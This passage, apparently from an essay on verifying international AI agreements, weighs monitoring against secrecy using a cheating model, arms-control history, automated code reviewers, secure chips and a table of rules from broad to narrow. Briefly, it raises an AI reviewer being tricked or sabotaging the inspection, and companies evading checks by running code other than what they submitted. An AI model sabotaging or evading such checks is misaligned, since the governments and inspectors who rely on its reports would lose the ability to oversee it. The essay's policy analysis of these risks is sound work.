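Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes it if it hasn't succeeded yet. S is the largest reward the other country can offer for compliance, which the cheat loses if caught. G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who gets caught.

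Suppose S is 2 and G is 10. If cheating has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must expose it at least 44% of the time. Raising the chance of success to 15% raises that minimum to 71%. Faster AI research could also raise the minimum for an AI agreement, because a secret project would need less time to succeed.

Monitoring could also reveal so many weaknesses that the inspecting country would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. If this happened whenever monitoring had more than a 60% chance of exposing cheating, the two countries could still make a deal when they needed a 44% chance, but not when they needed 71%. An agreement could therefore fail even if monitoring were cheap. Gan's model of a shared pause includes the price of monitoring but not this danger.

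Coe and Vaynman find the problem in several historical cases, including Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and security offices. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

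Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, partly because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Checking compliance would have required inspections, and Britain feared these would reveal how small its military stocks were.

The best evidence comes from the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, because the two countries first failed to agree and later succeeded. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. In the later talks it proposed continuous access to only one production site, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type but revealed no details of permitted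 ones.

Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections, so the sensor was not the only change. Vaynman has since argued that political upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can itself make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's page on *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). The history therefore supports the idea that better inspection methods help, but it doesn't show that they are enough.

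AI research may be harder to inspect than missiles, because inspectors often need the same information that a laboratory wants to keep secret. To confirm that a Chinese laboratory's code contained no new training method, an American inspector would have to read enough of it to learn how the laboratory trained its models. If the laboratory also worked for the army, the inspector might learn military secrets too.

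### Letting inspectors see less

An automated code reviewer could do for AI research what the sensor did for missiles. It would read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only findings relevant to the agreement, such as a file containing a new training algorithm. Human inspectors would see the details only when the reviewer flagged something.

Much of the burden would come from false alarms. Suppose a company makes 10,000 code changes a week, ten of which break the rules, and the reviewer catches 90% of violations but also flags 1% of lawful changes. Inspectors would receive about 109 flagged changes a week, of which only nine would be real violations. The company would have to explain the other hundred, revealing some of its methods each time. A university group making 200 lawful changes a week would have to explain about two.

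Automated review is not ready to support a treaty. Inspectors would need proof that the code they reviewed was always the code that ran, since a company could submit one version and run another. They would also need to know that the AI reviewer was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not sabotaging the inspection.

Secure hardware might solve the first problem. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and compare its memory with the work the chip's owner had declared, without passing on sensitive information. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2026, Scher still listed checks on chip use among the measures that need significant research and development before they can be used.

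Scher and Thiergart are nevertheless hopeful that physical access can often replace missing technology. This works well for counting chips, which reveals little about what a laboratory knows, but less well for checking research, because letting people read the code brings back the danger that automated review was meant to avoid.

Another possibility is a neutral inspector who sees everything but tells the other side only whether a country is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the conflict in principle, if both sides trusted the inspector to report cheating and to keep out spies. The CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq shows why they might not trust it. METR's work at Anthropic is a domestic version of this arrangement, and many readers may trust METR about what it could not publish. A rival government probably wouldn't accept a conclusion if the company under inspection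 had removed most of the evidence.

Some less revealing measures, such as whistleblower channels, are ready now. Governments could also require several employees from different parts of a company to regularly sign statements that it was doing no forbidden research. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and imposes criminal penalties for false statements. Such statements are cheap and reveal almost nothing, but they would do little to stop a determined government from hiding a project.

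### Narrow rules and checkable rules

Governments can also make checking easier by banning more than the military uses of a technology. Coe and Vaynman observe that the powers between the world wars could have banned all civilian and military motor vehicles. Spies could have spotted violations without inspections, but every country would have had to give up cars, lorries and tractors. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma: almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones.

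The table shows how this might work for AI, from the broadest rule to the narrowest.

| Rule | What inspectors would have to check | Harmless work it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| No AI training at all | Whether chips are training models or only running them | The hospital's tumour model |
| No training runs above a set size | How many chip-hours each run uses | Large runs for science or medicine |
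| No training methods outside an approved list | The code for each run | Tests of harmless new methods |
| No research likely to advance frontier AI | Code, plans and results, with expert judgment about each | Little in principle, but officials would make mistakes |

A limit on the size of training runs is relatively easy to check without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer customers' questions, but the groups could not work together efficiently on a large training run. But each group could still run small experiments, so the slow links would not enforce a ban on research.

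A slightly broader rule with a clearer definition could hinder legitimate research less than a narrow one that nobody could interpret. The narrowest rule would spare the most research if inspectors could apply it perfectly, but applying it would require the most intrusive access, and researchers who couldn't predict how experts would judge their work might avoid lawful topics.

Governments could also keep the ban narrow but monitor more widely. The hospital could train its tumour model if it registered the project, used an approved method and let an automated reviewer see the code but not the patients' scans. It would lose a little time and privacy instead of the whole project. This depends on the reviewer working well, so an agreement signed before the technology was ready might have to start with a broader ban. In it, both countries could commit to narrowing the ban as automated review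 passed tests they had accepted in advance.
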